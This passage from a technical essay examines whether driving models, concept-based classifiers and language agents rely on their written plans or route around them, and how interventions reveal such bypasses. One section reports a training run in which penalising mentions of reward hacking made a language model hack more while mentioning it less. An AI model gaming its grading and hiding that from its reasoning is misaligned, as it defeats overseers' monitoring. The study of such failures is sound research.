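Wagner and colleagues also ran removal tests on the four driving models. They hid the reasoning from the action expert in the Alpamayo models and cut it short in AutoVLA and OneVL. Scores rose slightly for Alpamayo-1.5 (from 4.69 to 4.81), Alpamayo 2 Super (5.06 to 5.10) and AutoVLA (3.13 to 3.30), and fell slightly for OneVL (3.91 to 3.85). Small improvements without reasoning aren't unusual. *LaST-VLA* (2026) reports that AutoVLA's designers had already found that written reasoning can make planning worse in some scenarios.

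In a corruption test, the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are, until the text became nonsense. One example mixed stray English words with computer code and Chinese characters. The match between text and trajectory fell sharply, but driving quality fell much less. They could run this test only on the Alpamayo models, where the temperature affects the text but not the trajectory. In AutoVLA the same setting controls both, so worse driving could have come from randomness in the trajectory.

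A corruption test would have been pointless for OneVL, because changing the text of its reasoning wouldn't change the car's path. The model first produces latent reasoning tokens, which are lists of numbers that don't correspond to words. It computes the trajectory from these tokens, and a separate decoder translates them into text for people to read. When Wagner and colleagues removed OneVL's reasoning, they removed the latent tokens.

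OneVL's text has no influence on its trajectory, yet the two matched more often than in the other three driving models. All the actions stated in the text agreed with the trajectory in 39% of scenarios, compared with 14% to 29% for the others. OneVL's text and trajectory come from the same latent tokens, which is enough to make them agree, so agreement alone doesn't show that a model's text influences its driving.

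The driving scores in these tests can also stay the same when the trajectory changes, if the new trajectory is equally good. Manalu and colleagues measured how far the trajectory moved, using a different set of recordings and subtracting the effect of rewording, as in their other tests. Deleting the text moved AutoVLA's trajectory by an average of 67 centimetres, and replacing it with meaningless filler moved it by 44. Replacing the decision with a wrong one moved it by only 26. AutoVLA's trajectory seems to depend more on having some text in that position than on whether the text is correct.

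Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its text moved the trajectory by only half a centimetre, but a wrong decision in the text moved it by 64 centimetres. Without text, the action expert can get the same decision from the images. Text that contradicts the images evidently has some influence on the trajectory, which Wagner and colleagues' removal test couldn't detect.

The KITScenes scores are also limited because they are open-loop. The researchers score one prediction for each scenario, and other road users don't react to it. A small error therefore lowers the score only slightly, even if it would grow as the car drove on, and a model gets no credit for correcting itself. The scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the results of letting the car drive in a separate simulation. The usual measure, distance from the expert's path, had a weaker correlation, but 0.59 still leaves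 most of the variation in those results unexplained.

### When false text changes the driving

Nguyen and colleagues let the models drive in the CARLA simulator and replaced their reasoning at every step. On an empty road, they gave Alpamayo-1.5 text about a car that wasn't there. After 5.9 seconds, the vehicle it was driving was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. As a control, they fed the model's own text back in the same way, and its predictions didn't change.

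They then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. With its own reasoning, Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the false text had no effect. The text appears to have less influence when the images show the danger more clearly.

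ORION also reacted to new text, but not to its meaning. One passage that made it brake had just as much effect with its words in random order, and repeating the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. In ordinary driving, though, ORION's stated intentions matched its speed more often than the Alpamayo models' did.

The results for Alpamayo-1.5 differ from those in *CausalDriveBench*, where text calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration produced nearly identical trajectories as long as the model had its cameras or the car's past motion. The simulator may account for much of the difference. Alpamayo learned from real recordings, and Nguyen and colleagues expect the unfamiliar graphics to weaken its vision and exaggerate the influence of the text. They therefore treat the measured effects as an upper limit. Still, the crashes with pedestrians show that text can cause harm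 even in a model that drives almost the same without it.

### Seeing a hazard without braking for it

A car that hits an obstacle may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it without responding. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities for Alpamayo-1.5, using pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58% of the predictions for scenes that contained one.

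A simple classifier that read only the model's stored image features could distinguish scenes with and without an obstacle almost perfectly. Yet the model planned to enter the obstacle's space in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away. At 8 metres it usually braked nearly to a stop, but too late. As with the probes on the Sokoban network, finding information in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model acts on it.

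The failure also occurred when the car could keep replanning as it approached. In 24 simulated scenes where it had to brake for a stopped vehicle ahead, it slowed by about 2 metres per second on average, but hit the vehicle in 13 of them. But Nguyen and colleagues' car always stopped for a stationary vehicle when it used its own reasoning. Their simulation had a speed limit of 8.5 metres per second and a long approach on a straight road, which may have made stopping easier.

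Cercola and colleagues tested what the planned speed depends on by removing or replacing one input at a time in 120 real recordings. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and replacing the reasoning changed it least. The cameras mattered much more for sideways movement.

As with DriveMind, any planner would do some of this, because without the past motion it has to guess the car's speed. Cercola and colleagues also report that in real recordings with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance depended on the car's speed but not on the distance to the object. Most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, which a careful driver wouldn't have braked for either. The matched pairs are better evidence, because the car's speed is the same in both scenes and it needs to stop in only one of them.

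Cercola and colleagues compared the reasoning text with the braking directly by placing a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead, either in line with the lane or turned sideways across it. Turning it sideways increased the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop from 10% to 99%, yet the planned distance was 41 centimetres longer. Someone reading the text would have expected a very different response, although the experiment doesn't isolate the text's effect because turning the vehicle also changed the images.

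The remaining possibility was that the action expert can't produce a sufficiently hard stop. To test this, Cercola and colleagues added a correction to each step in which the expert refines its trajectory:

new trajectory = old trajectory + usual refinement − η·∇E

Here E is a penalty that grows as the planned path extends past a safe stopping point, ∇E is the direction in which the penalty increases fastest, and η sets the strength of the correction. The correction didn't change the model's weights. Given the obstacle's exact position, it reduced the share of paths that ran into the obstacle from 58% to 14.5%. All the remaining collisions were at 8 metres, where there was too little room to stop. In the 24 scenes with a stopped vehicle ahead, collisions fell from 13 to none.

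The model could therefore detect the hazard and was able to brake for it, but detecting the hazard had too little influence on whether it braked. Cercola and colleagues also estimated the obstacle's position from the model's own image features, without using the exact position. At new locations in the same simulator, this cut the share of paths that ran into obstacles from 65% to 12%. The method didn't transfer to a second simulator with more realistic graphics, where the detector had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from one driving ahead. All the hazards in the study were simulated, because human drivers rarely get into such situations and recordings are scarce.

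The written reasoning had some value as an alarm. On a separate set of scenes, a detector based on the image features recognised 71% of the cases that needed intervention. Also flagging cases in which the model wrote that the car should slow or stop raised this to 87%, but it raised false alarms from 11% to 18%. With a stronger image detector, though, using the text raised correct detections by less than one percentage point and false alarms by almost 17 points.

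## How routes around the planner arise in training

Alpamayo's designers gave its action expert access to the image features, but training determined how much the expert would use them. At each step of training, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the agent's error, or loss, whether or not the weight belongs to the planner. Several properties of gradient descent favour routes around the planner, and more than one can affect the same agent.

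### A short path learns faster than a long one

The effect already appears in an agent with three weights. The agent receives a number x and should output the same number. Its direct path multiplies x by w. Its planner path has two steps, which multiply x by u and then by v. The agent adds the two results:

output = (w + uv)·x

It is right for every x whenever w + uv = 1. Let r = 1 − w − uv be the part still missing, and let the loss be ½r², with x scaled so that its average square is 1. If the steps of gradient descent are so small that the weights move continuously, which researchers call gradient flow, then

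dw/dt = r

du/dt = r·v

dv/dt = r·u

The missing part r drives all three weights, but u and v also depend on each other, so each learns slowly while the other is small. Suppose that w starts at 0 and that u and v both start at u0. They then stay equal, so du/dt = r·u. Dividing this by dw/dt removes both r and time:

du/dw = u, and therefore u = u0·e^w

Training ends when nothing is missing, which means that w + u0²·e^(2w) = 1. This equation has no simple solution, but a calculator can find w for any starting value:

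| Starting value u0 | Final direct path, w | Final planner path, uv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.935 | 6.5% |
| 0.43 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.145 | 85.5% |

With u0 = 0.1, the planner's contribution at first grows 50 times more slowly than the direct path's. By the time the planner's weights are large enough to learn quickly, the direct path has removed most of the error they would have learned from. With u0 = 0.8, the planner's contribution grows faster from the start. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), an early analysis of networks that only multiply and add, likewise concluded that large initial strengths are crucial for deep networks to learn fast.

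Skip connections give short routes a similar advantage. Suppose ten layers each compute x + h(x), and a small change in x changes h(x) by a tenth as much. The signal that training sends back through the ten layers grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59. Multiplying out (1 + 0.1)¹⁰ gives one term for every route, and the routes that pass through at most two h's account for 94% of the total. Without the skip connections, the signal would shrink to a ten-billionth of its original size. Designers need skip connections to train deep networks, but these connections also give short routes most of the early learning.

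### What the three-weight example leaves out

Real training takes steps of a finite size, which can change the outcome. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies networks that add up several paths of multiplications, as in the example. With small steps, one path learned the whole task. With large steps, one path still did so at first, but the loss around that solution was so steep that training overshot and began to oscillate. The oscillations gradually moved part of the task to the other paths. This happened even when one path had three layers and the other seven, although the shorter path kept the larger share. Small nonlinear networks with two equally deep paths behaved the same way.

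However, large steps can favour a skip connection over the planner. The paths in Kim and Lee's experiments had at least three layers, whereas the direct path in the example has one. The steepness of the loss at a solution of the example is 1 + 2uv, which is lowest when the planner does nothing, so large steps favour the direct path. With u0 = 0.8 and steps of size 1, the planner ends up doing about 23% of the task instead of 85.5%.

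The result also depends on the training algorithm. Many agents train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's steps so that weights with small gradients change about as fast as the others. If all three weights grew at exactly the same speed from u0 = 0.1, the planner would end with 44% instead of 6.5%.

In the example, both paths also receive the same number, and either can solve the task alone. A real planner should supply something the direct path can't easily compute, such as where a ghost will be in five moves. The race between the paths affects only the parts of a decision that both could produce.

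### An easy input already predicts the action

Even when two paths are equally long, one may have an input that is easier to learn from. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) analyses a model that adds the outputs of a text branch and an image branch. The same prediction error trains both branches, like r in the example. The text contains less noise, so the text branch soon removes most of the error, leaving little to train the image branch. The paper classes this as shortcut learning, the problem that Song and colleagues saw in their driving agents.

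Both *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) and *MILES* (2025) refer to the "greedy learner hypothesis", which holds that networks with several inputs tend to rely on whichever input lowers the loss fastest. Adding a slower input can even make the network worse. *SiMO* (2026) reports that a detector trained jointly on cameras and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, did worse than one trained on LiDAR alone. It suggests that the LiDAR branch learns faster and keeps the camera branch from training properly. The poorly trained camera features presumably added noise instead of being ignored.

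A driving model can learn to use the car's speed and recent path more easily than its own written reasoning. The reasoning can help only after the model has learned to write something relevant and to convert it into a trajectory.

Removing easy examples may not be enough to prevent this. Song and colleagues sampled each type of training scene in proportion to the square root of its frequency, so a type 100 times as common as another supplied only ten times as many examples. Only 27% of the scenes were simple ones, such as standing still, yet their agent without images or reasoning drove as well as the full agent. They also found that OmniDrive's designers had limited success in reducing its dependence on the car's motion data by training it on counterfactual questions.

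### Distillation copies the planner's results into the policy

Some designers train a policy to reproduce the planner's decisions, as in MuZero and BMPC. The loss measures how much the policy differs from the planner, so the better the training works, the less the planner adds to the policy's decisions.

Wang and colleagues update BMPC's networks on batches of 256 stored situations, and at every tenth update they rerun the planner on 20 of them. They replan for 0.8% of the training samples, while earlier methods usually replan for 99% or more, and this adds only 10% to 20% to the training time. They suggest running the policy without the planner on robots that have to react quickly.

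The planner influences such a policy only through what the policy learned in training. If an engineer corrects a fault in the world model, the planner's proposals change at once, but the policy behaves as before until someone retrains it. An inspector who looked only at the corrected planner would think the fault was gone.

### Training learns around an unreliable planner

A planner that makes mistakes gives training a good reason to rely on something else. Suppose the direct path estimates the distance to an obstacle with a typical error of 1 metre and the planner with a typical error of 3 metres, and that the errors are independent and average out to zero. The weighted average with the smallest squared error gives the planner a weight of

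1² / (1² + 3²) = 10%

This is sensible and resembles how the Imagination-Augmented Agent handled its faulty world model. If the planner's typical error later falls to half a metre, the best weight rises to 80%.

Training may make this correction slowly or never, because a path that is weak early on can stay weak after the cause is gone. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes this in networks with two paths. A temporary deficit in one path early in training led the other to learn more of the task, and the effect was larger in deeper networks. A world model that learns alongside the policy is in a similar position, since its predictions are usually worst at the beginning.

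The three-weight example gives a rough estimate of how much the planner's share of the task falls when it is connected late. Suppose the planner path starts at the favourable value of 0.8 but is connected only once the direct path has reached w = 0.9. The two paths then add up to more than 1, so training shrinks both. The planner ends up with 37% of the task, compared with 85.5% if it had been connected from the start.

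### No term in the loss rewards use of the plan

In the example, every combination with w + uv = 1 has zero loss, from an agent that relies entirely on its planner to one that ignores it. The combination that training reaches therefore depends on the starting values and the step size.

The same is true of much larger models. When Song and colleagues trained their agents on example drives, the agents predicted each token of the reasoning and the trajectory given the correct tokens before it, and the loss summed their errors. Neither this loss nor the rewards in their reinforcement learning depended on whether the trajectory followed the reasoning.

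Researchers have measured the consequences most carefully in image classifiers. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can recognise, such as "curved beak", and then uses them to predict a label, such as the species of a bird. The concepts seldom contain everything that determines the label, so many designers add a side channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes the resulting label predictor as

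f(ĉ, ψ(x))

where ĉ stands for the predicted concepts and ψ(x) for an unrestricted representation of the image x. The concepts correspond to an agent's readable plan, and the side channel is the bypass.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replaced the content of the side channel with a value that didn't depend on the image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same. In one task, the model adds two handwritten digits, and the concepts identify the digits. These concepts are enough to determine the sum, yet models trained only for accuracy still relied on the side channel. Some predictions may have changed because the input was unfamiliar, since the replacement in several of these models was an average over all the training images.

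Debot and Marra also point out that a model may bypass its concepts because its predictor is too simple to use them, even when they contain all the information it needs. Suppose a label applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. A predictor that only computes a weighted sum of the concepts can't express this rule. But if the side channel supplies "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", a weighted sum of those is enough. In an agent, a complete and correct plan could similarly go unused because the part that should carry it out is too simple.

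### How much passes around the concepts

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the leak on a standard collection of 11,788 bird photographs from 200 species. They compared a plain concept bottleneck model with a concept embedding model, which gives its label predictor a list of numbers for each concept as well as a score. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict the species from the concept scores alone. The gap between the model's accuracy and this classifier's estimates how much of the model's accuracy depends on information that bypasses the scores. They made the comparison once with concept labels that were the same for every bird of a species, and once with labels for each photograph.

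| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from concept scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |
| Plain bottleneck | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Plain bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |

The plain model has no side channel, so its gap probably comes from differences in how the two classifiers learned. Those differences may also explain a few points of the embedding model's gap, but they are unlikely to account for all 15.

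Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. The embedding model's score for the concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The blur had affected the decision while barely changing the concept score, which is the part that people are supposed to read.

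Information can also leak through the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues took a model that scored each concept from small patches of the image and trained it on the species as well as the concepts. The scores then predicted the species better (55% instead of 43%) but the concepts worse (71% instead of 90%). A score labelled "wing colour" evidently now partly represented the species. Similarly, if a planner learns from the agent's final reward, its output may become more useful to the rest of the network while its labels become less accurate.

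### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also move a decision out of the readable text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a language model, describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good grade through a flaw in the grading instead of by doing the task. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

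Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the solutions that are typical of hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from what was graded, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

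Such a penalty can backfire. Suppose a successful hack scores 1 point, mentioning it in the text subtracts 0.6, and an honest attempt scores 0.5 on average. A hack that the text mentions then scores 0.4, which is less than honest work, but a hack that it doesn't mention still scores the full 1 point. Training increases whatever scores highest, so the penalty pushes the agent to hack without mentioning it.

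The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. This relative drop of 28% is much smaller than the 61% drop in hacking-related words, so the remaining mentions may have become shorter or milder. Someone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would then miss more than the 36.4% of hacks that went unmentioned. The figures don't show where the model made the unmentioned decisions. It may have worked them out in its hidden state, or it may have kept reasoning in the text with words that no longer looked like hacking. Only the first would fully bypass the written reasoning, but both would mislead an inspector.

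### Training choices that keep the planner in use

One option is to train the planner before connecting the direct path. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) argues that joint training amplifies small initial imbalances between inputs, so the outcome depends on their relative strengths at the start. The difference between u0 = 0.1 and u0 = 0.8 illustrates how much a head start can matter. But the head start has to cover the whole path from the planner to the action. Weber and colleagues trained the world model of their Imagination-Augmented Agent in advance, but the encoder that interprets its rollouts still had to learn during joint training, which made the planner's path more like one with a large weight and a small one.

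Designers can also make the direct path learn more slowly. After each pass through the training data, *MILES* estimates how much each input contributes and lowers the learning rate of the dominant one. In the three-weight example, making the direct path learn ten times more slowly changes the formula to u = u0·e^(10w). From u0 = 0.1, the planner ends up handling 78% of the task instead of 6.5%. This slows learning early on, when the direct path would have made most of the progress.

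Random dropping, which switches off the direct path in some fraction of the training examples, has a stronger effect because it changes which solutions have a low loss. The error is 1 − uv in those examples and 1 − w − uv in the others, so both are zero only when uv = 1 and w = 0. Any fraction above zero would therefore eventually give the planner the whole task, though this could take very long if the fraction is small. If the direct path also receives information that the planner lacks, the best solution uses the direct path only for that information.

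Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* by randomly dropping the whole side channel while training concept models. With almost no dropping, the concepts accounted for less than half of the predictive importance. More frequent dropping raised this share and also increased the accuracy gained when a person replaced wrong concepts with the right ones.

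How much the side channel improved accuracy depended on how much the concepts left out. For clothing photographs with a complete set of concepts, accuracy was 92.3% without the side channel and 92.4% with it. Dropping the side channel more often during training reduced accuracy slightly. With an incomplete set, accuracy was only 57.1% without the side channel, compared with 92.4% with it, and it stayed high even when training dropped the side channel almost every time. A simple classifier that received the true concepts got only 60% right, so the side channel must still have supplied much of the information the model used. It seems to have done so mainly where the concepts were insufficient, since its output varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts, which the concepts don't identify, but hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which they do. Dropping a bypass during training therefore discourages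 unnecessary use of it, but the model can still use it.

Debot and Marra added the missing term to the loss to discourage the bypass directly. It penalises differences between the model's normal prediction and its prediction with the side channel disabled. On photographs of celebrities, where one task was to judge whether a person is young, a model with a simple final layer reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Its largest weights moved from unlabelled side-channel numbers to concepts such as grey hair. The penalty increased independence from the side channel more than random dropping did. On digit addition, however, models whose final layer was too simple could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, at any penalty strength.

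To apply such a penalty to an agent, designers would compare its normal action with the action it takes given only the plan. They would have to limit the penalty to choices the plan is supposed to settle, such as whether to go left or right, because a driving model still needs the images for finer details.

The strictest choice is to remove the direct path. Saralajew and colleagues built a bird classifier that scores each concept separately from small image patches, without training those scores on the species, and predicts the species from the scores alone. With one set of concept labels per species, it identified 43% of the birds, compared with 77% for the concept embedding model. Part of this gap comes from the small patches, which make some concepts hard to recognise. Even without the direct path, the scores didn't always measure the concepts they were named for. All birds of a species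 had the same concept labels in training, and the head is a good clue to the species, so the model often scored concepts about the body, wings and tail from the head.

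## Which interventions reveal a bypass, and which can miss it

Most designers keep the direct path, so an inspector usually has to interfere with a finished agent to learn how much it uses its plan. The cases so far used seven kinds of test. A test that has no effect is usually harder to interpret than one that has an effect.

| Test | What stays fixed | What a change proves | What a null result leaves open | Cases |
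|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: delete or hide the plan | Weights, observation | The agent needs something in that position | The agent may make the same choice by default, or another route may take over | MuZero without search, Alpamayo without its text |
| Corruption: degrade the plan | Weights, observation | An intact plan matters, or the damage itself upset the agent | Enough of the plan may have survived | Alpamayo with nonsense text, robots with noisy predicted futures |
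| Replacement: insert a different plan | Weights, observation | If the action follows the new plan, the plan influences that choice | The agent may have rejected this particular plan | AutoVLA, the Sokoban network |
| New input, old plan | Weights, plan | Information reaches the action directly | Other information may still take the direct path | Language models given hints |
| Perfect world model | Decision rule, policy prior, value function | The agent uses its model, and the model's errors matter | The model may be good enough, or the agent may ignore it | MuZero |
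| Patching one path | Weights, activations on other paths | That path can carry information that affects the action | Another path may carry the same information | Leela's policy network |
| Retraining control | Training data and the rest of the design | The plan helped during training, during action or both | The original agent may still depend on its plan | Fast-WAM, DriveMind |

Replacing the plan comes closest to measuring the indirect effect, and changing the input under a fixed plan measures the direct effect. The other tests mainly help explain those two results.

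### When the agent would have done the same anyway

Removing a plan doesn't change an agent's choice if the agent would make the same choice by default. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave language-model agents customer-service tasks with two records, A and B, to look up in either order. They wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which record to read first. On 96 retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna read A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Removing the A-first plan lowered the rate of reading A first by 6 percentage points, while replacing it with the B-first plan lowered the rate by about 91.

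A model's default can depend on something as trivial as the order of its input. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of a customer's records in another experiment, Luna's preference for A without a plan fell from 96.7% to zero. The effect of removing the A-first plan therefore rose from 3.3 points to 100, although Luna followed whichever plan it received equally well in both orders. Alpamayo-1.5's driving fits this pattern too, since a wrong decision in its text changed the trajectory far more than deleting the text did.

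A replacement test can mislead in a different way, because an agent may consider the new plan and reject it. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test on 400 decisions in simulated household tasks, where researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse of two actions. The original model took that action 81.75% of the time, and 28.25% of the time after it was trained to judge actions critically. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that the model had stopped using its reasoning, when it may have become better at recognising a bad argument. Li and colleagues' plans avoid this problem because both orders are acceptable.

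Replacement tests also need a control for the effect of changing any text. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), inserting a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases. Transplanting reasoning that favoured another action had a much larger effect, giving that action an average probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the original action. Reasoning text had less influence when the model already strongly preferred an action, so an average over easy and difficult decisions can understate its influence on the difficult ones.

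*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) requires the action both to change with the information that should decide it and to stay the same when only irrelevant cues change. An agent that changes its action after every edit fails this test, but would look highly responsive in a replacement test without a control.

### Giving the agent a perfect world model

When an agent does badly, its world model may have misled it, or it may have made poor use of a good model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, separate these by giving the same decision rule a perfect model. If J* is the best achievable score, then

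J* − J(learned model) = [J* − J(perfect model)] + [J(perfect model) − J(learned model)]

The first bracket is the loss that remains even with a perfect model, and the second is the effect of the learned model's errors. If the best possible agent scored 100, and this agent scored 90 with a perfect model and 70 with its own, the decision rule would account for 10 points of the loss and the model's errors for 20. The second bracket can be negative, because model errors sometimes happen to help a limited planner.

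They also prove that watching the agent isn't enough to calculate this split in general, however many episodes one records. The missing information may concern actions the agent never tries.

If replacing the learned model with a perfect one makes no difference, the learned model may already be accurate enough, or the agent may not be using it. Substituting a deliberately bad model can help distinguish these cases, since an agent that ignores its model will act the same way with the bad one. The bad model should be wrong about the actions the agent is considering, because errors elsewhere may not affect its choice.

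An intervention's result can also depend on the rest of the planner. In He and colleagues' tests of MuZero, removing the learned policy prior hurt the search more with the learned model than with a perfect one, except in Breakout. Extra simulations soon reduced this loss with the perfect model but not with the learned one. Comparing the two models only with the learned prior in place would have hidden some of the learned model's weaknesses.

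### Two routes that can each do the job

Suppose a car brakes for an obstacle if either its camera path or its written plan calls for it, and both normally do. An experimenter cuts the two routes separately and then together:

| Camera path | Plan path | Obstacles for which the car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 100% |
| Cut | Intact | 100% |
| Intact | Cut | 100% |
| Cut | Cut | 0% |

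The double cut shows that the car needs at least one of the two routes to brake, even though the single cuts make each seem unnecessary. This doesn't mean that the plan controls the braking, because the camera path would still brake if the plan were to drive on. The car would therefore be safe if the plan missed an obstacle, but not if it invented one.

The same problem affects attempts to list the important parts of a network. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) gives the example of a majority vote among identical components. With five voters, any three are enough to reproduce every decision. A researcher who lists only three can therefore perfectly pass a test of whether the listed parts are sufficient, and still miss the other two.

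The number of combinations to test grows quickly. The small version of the language model GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a faster way to find backups, which is to remove the heads known to do the job and see which others become more important. The researchers ranked the heads by importance and measured how often one of eight known backups outranked a randomly chosen other head. This happened 60% of the time when they removed heads one at a time from the intact network, barely better than the 50% expected by chance, and 94% of the time when they removed the three main heads first.

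With a labelled planner and one known direct path, it makes sense to test cutting neither, either one, or both, since there are only four combinations. If the agent still makes sensible choices with both cut, information must be reaching the action by an unknown route.

### The same score from different actions

A delivery robot might make 100 decisions about which way to go round an obstacle. In 50 of them, one side is blocked, and the camera image is enough for the robot to choose the other. In the other 50, both sides are equally good, and the robot follows its plan. If an experimenter reverses the plan, the robot changes sides in those 50 cases but still completes every delivery on time, so its score doesn't change.

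Losses and gains can also cancel out. Let s be an agent's score on a task and s' its score after the intervention. Two possible measures are

change in the average = |average of s' − average of s|

average change = average of |s' − s|

If the intervention raises the score by 1 on half the tasks and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average score stays the same even though the score on every task has changed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about this kind of cancellation and prefer to compare the outputs on each example. For an agent, an inspector has to compare the actions themselves, because comparing scores task by task would show no change for the delivery robot.

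Li and colleagues measured how plans affected both early choices and final success in 1,080 complete tasks. The agents' early choices responded strongly to the plans, but success rates with a plan ranged from 19.4 points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one. In the retail and airline tasks, the uncertainty range for every difference included zero. A plan can therefore strongly influence what an agent looks at first without clearly affecting whether it succeeds.

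The opposite mistake is to treat a large drop in score, such as TD-MPC2's when its planner is removed, as proof that most actions depended on the plan. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by reporting how often the intervention changes the action, by how much, and how it affects the score.

### When later layers compensate

Removing one part of a network can change what the remaining parts do. *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 study of GPT-2, reported backup heads that compensate in this way. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the original answer. Other late layers, which normally lowered the score of the most likely answer,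 lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of what the replacement had removed.

Suppose a layer adds 10 points to an answer's score in the intact network, and later layers restore 7 of them when an experimenter removes that layer. The removal test then shows a loss of only 3 points. If the experimenter also freezes the later layers at their original activations, the score falls by the full 10.

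We need the planner's contribution in the intact network to explain what the agent did, but we should let the rest of the network respond to the planner's removal if we want to predict how the agent would act without a planner.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Early researchers had suspected that dropout taught networks to detect damage and switch something on in response, as the term "self-repair" suggests. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports imperfect self-repair of many single attention heads in another model, including heads in the last layer, which have no later attention layers to take over.

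More recent work suggests that much of this compensation isn't a response to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. The researchers varied the signal λ in these neurons from +1, its normal value, through 0 to −1, its value for the opposite answer. The contribution E of many later components followed a straight line:

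E = own + γ·λ

A component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact network, so it works against the answer. When λ falls to 0, it contributes +1 and appears to be compensating, but it follows the same rule throughout and has only lost the signal it was opposing. Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights with a negative slope.

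Setting a neuron to zero, setting it to its average and copying its value from another input correspond to different values of λ, and the amount of signal the first two remove can vary between prompts. Ahmad and colleagues therefore recommend treating each intervention as a dose. An inspector could apply this to an agent by weakening its plan in several steps. But the linear relationship held only within the normal range of activations, and the researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not apply to networks in general.

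### Following a single path

Path patching tests one route between two parts of a network while holding the others fixed. It builds on activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching. The researchers give the sending part its activations from an altered input and freeze the attention heads in between at their original values. They record what reaches the receiving part, then insert only that into a final run on the original input.

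Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended this method to any set of paths. Consider a small agent with a planner f₀ and a later layer f₁, each with a skip connection round it:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. The method gives each its own label:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Changing only x₃ tests the path through the planner and then the later layer. Suppose the planner, f₀, doubles its input and the later layer, f₁, triples its input. When x falls from 1 to 0, the output falls from 12 to 0. Changing x₃ alone lowers the output by 6, x₂ alone by 3, x₁ alone by 2 and x₀ alone by 1. The two paths through the planner therefore account for 8 of the 12, and the two that bypass it account for the other 4. In a real network the effects seldom add up this neatly, so the experimenter also has to change several paths together.

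Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to a two-layer network that had learned to repeat phrases. For example, after reading "I missed you so bad I missed you so", it predicts "bad". An explanation with a few paths accounted for only 28.2% of the effect of the two attention heads mainly responsible for the repetition. Adding more paths raised the figure to 73.5%. A diagram of an agent's planner could be incomplete in the same way, even if every connection it shows is real.

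*APP* (2025) describes path patching as still one of the most widely used methods for finding such routes. It also cautions that automated searches can be noisy and may leave out components that worsen the network's performance. Such a search might therefore miss a bypass like Leela's late preference for safe play, which can override a winning sacrifice.

### When a patch does more than the network does

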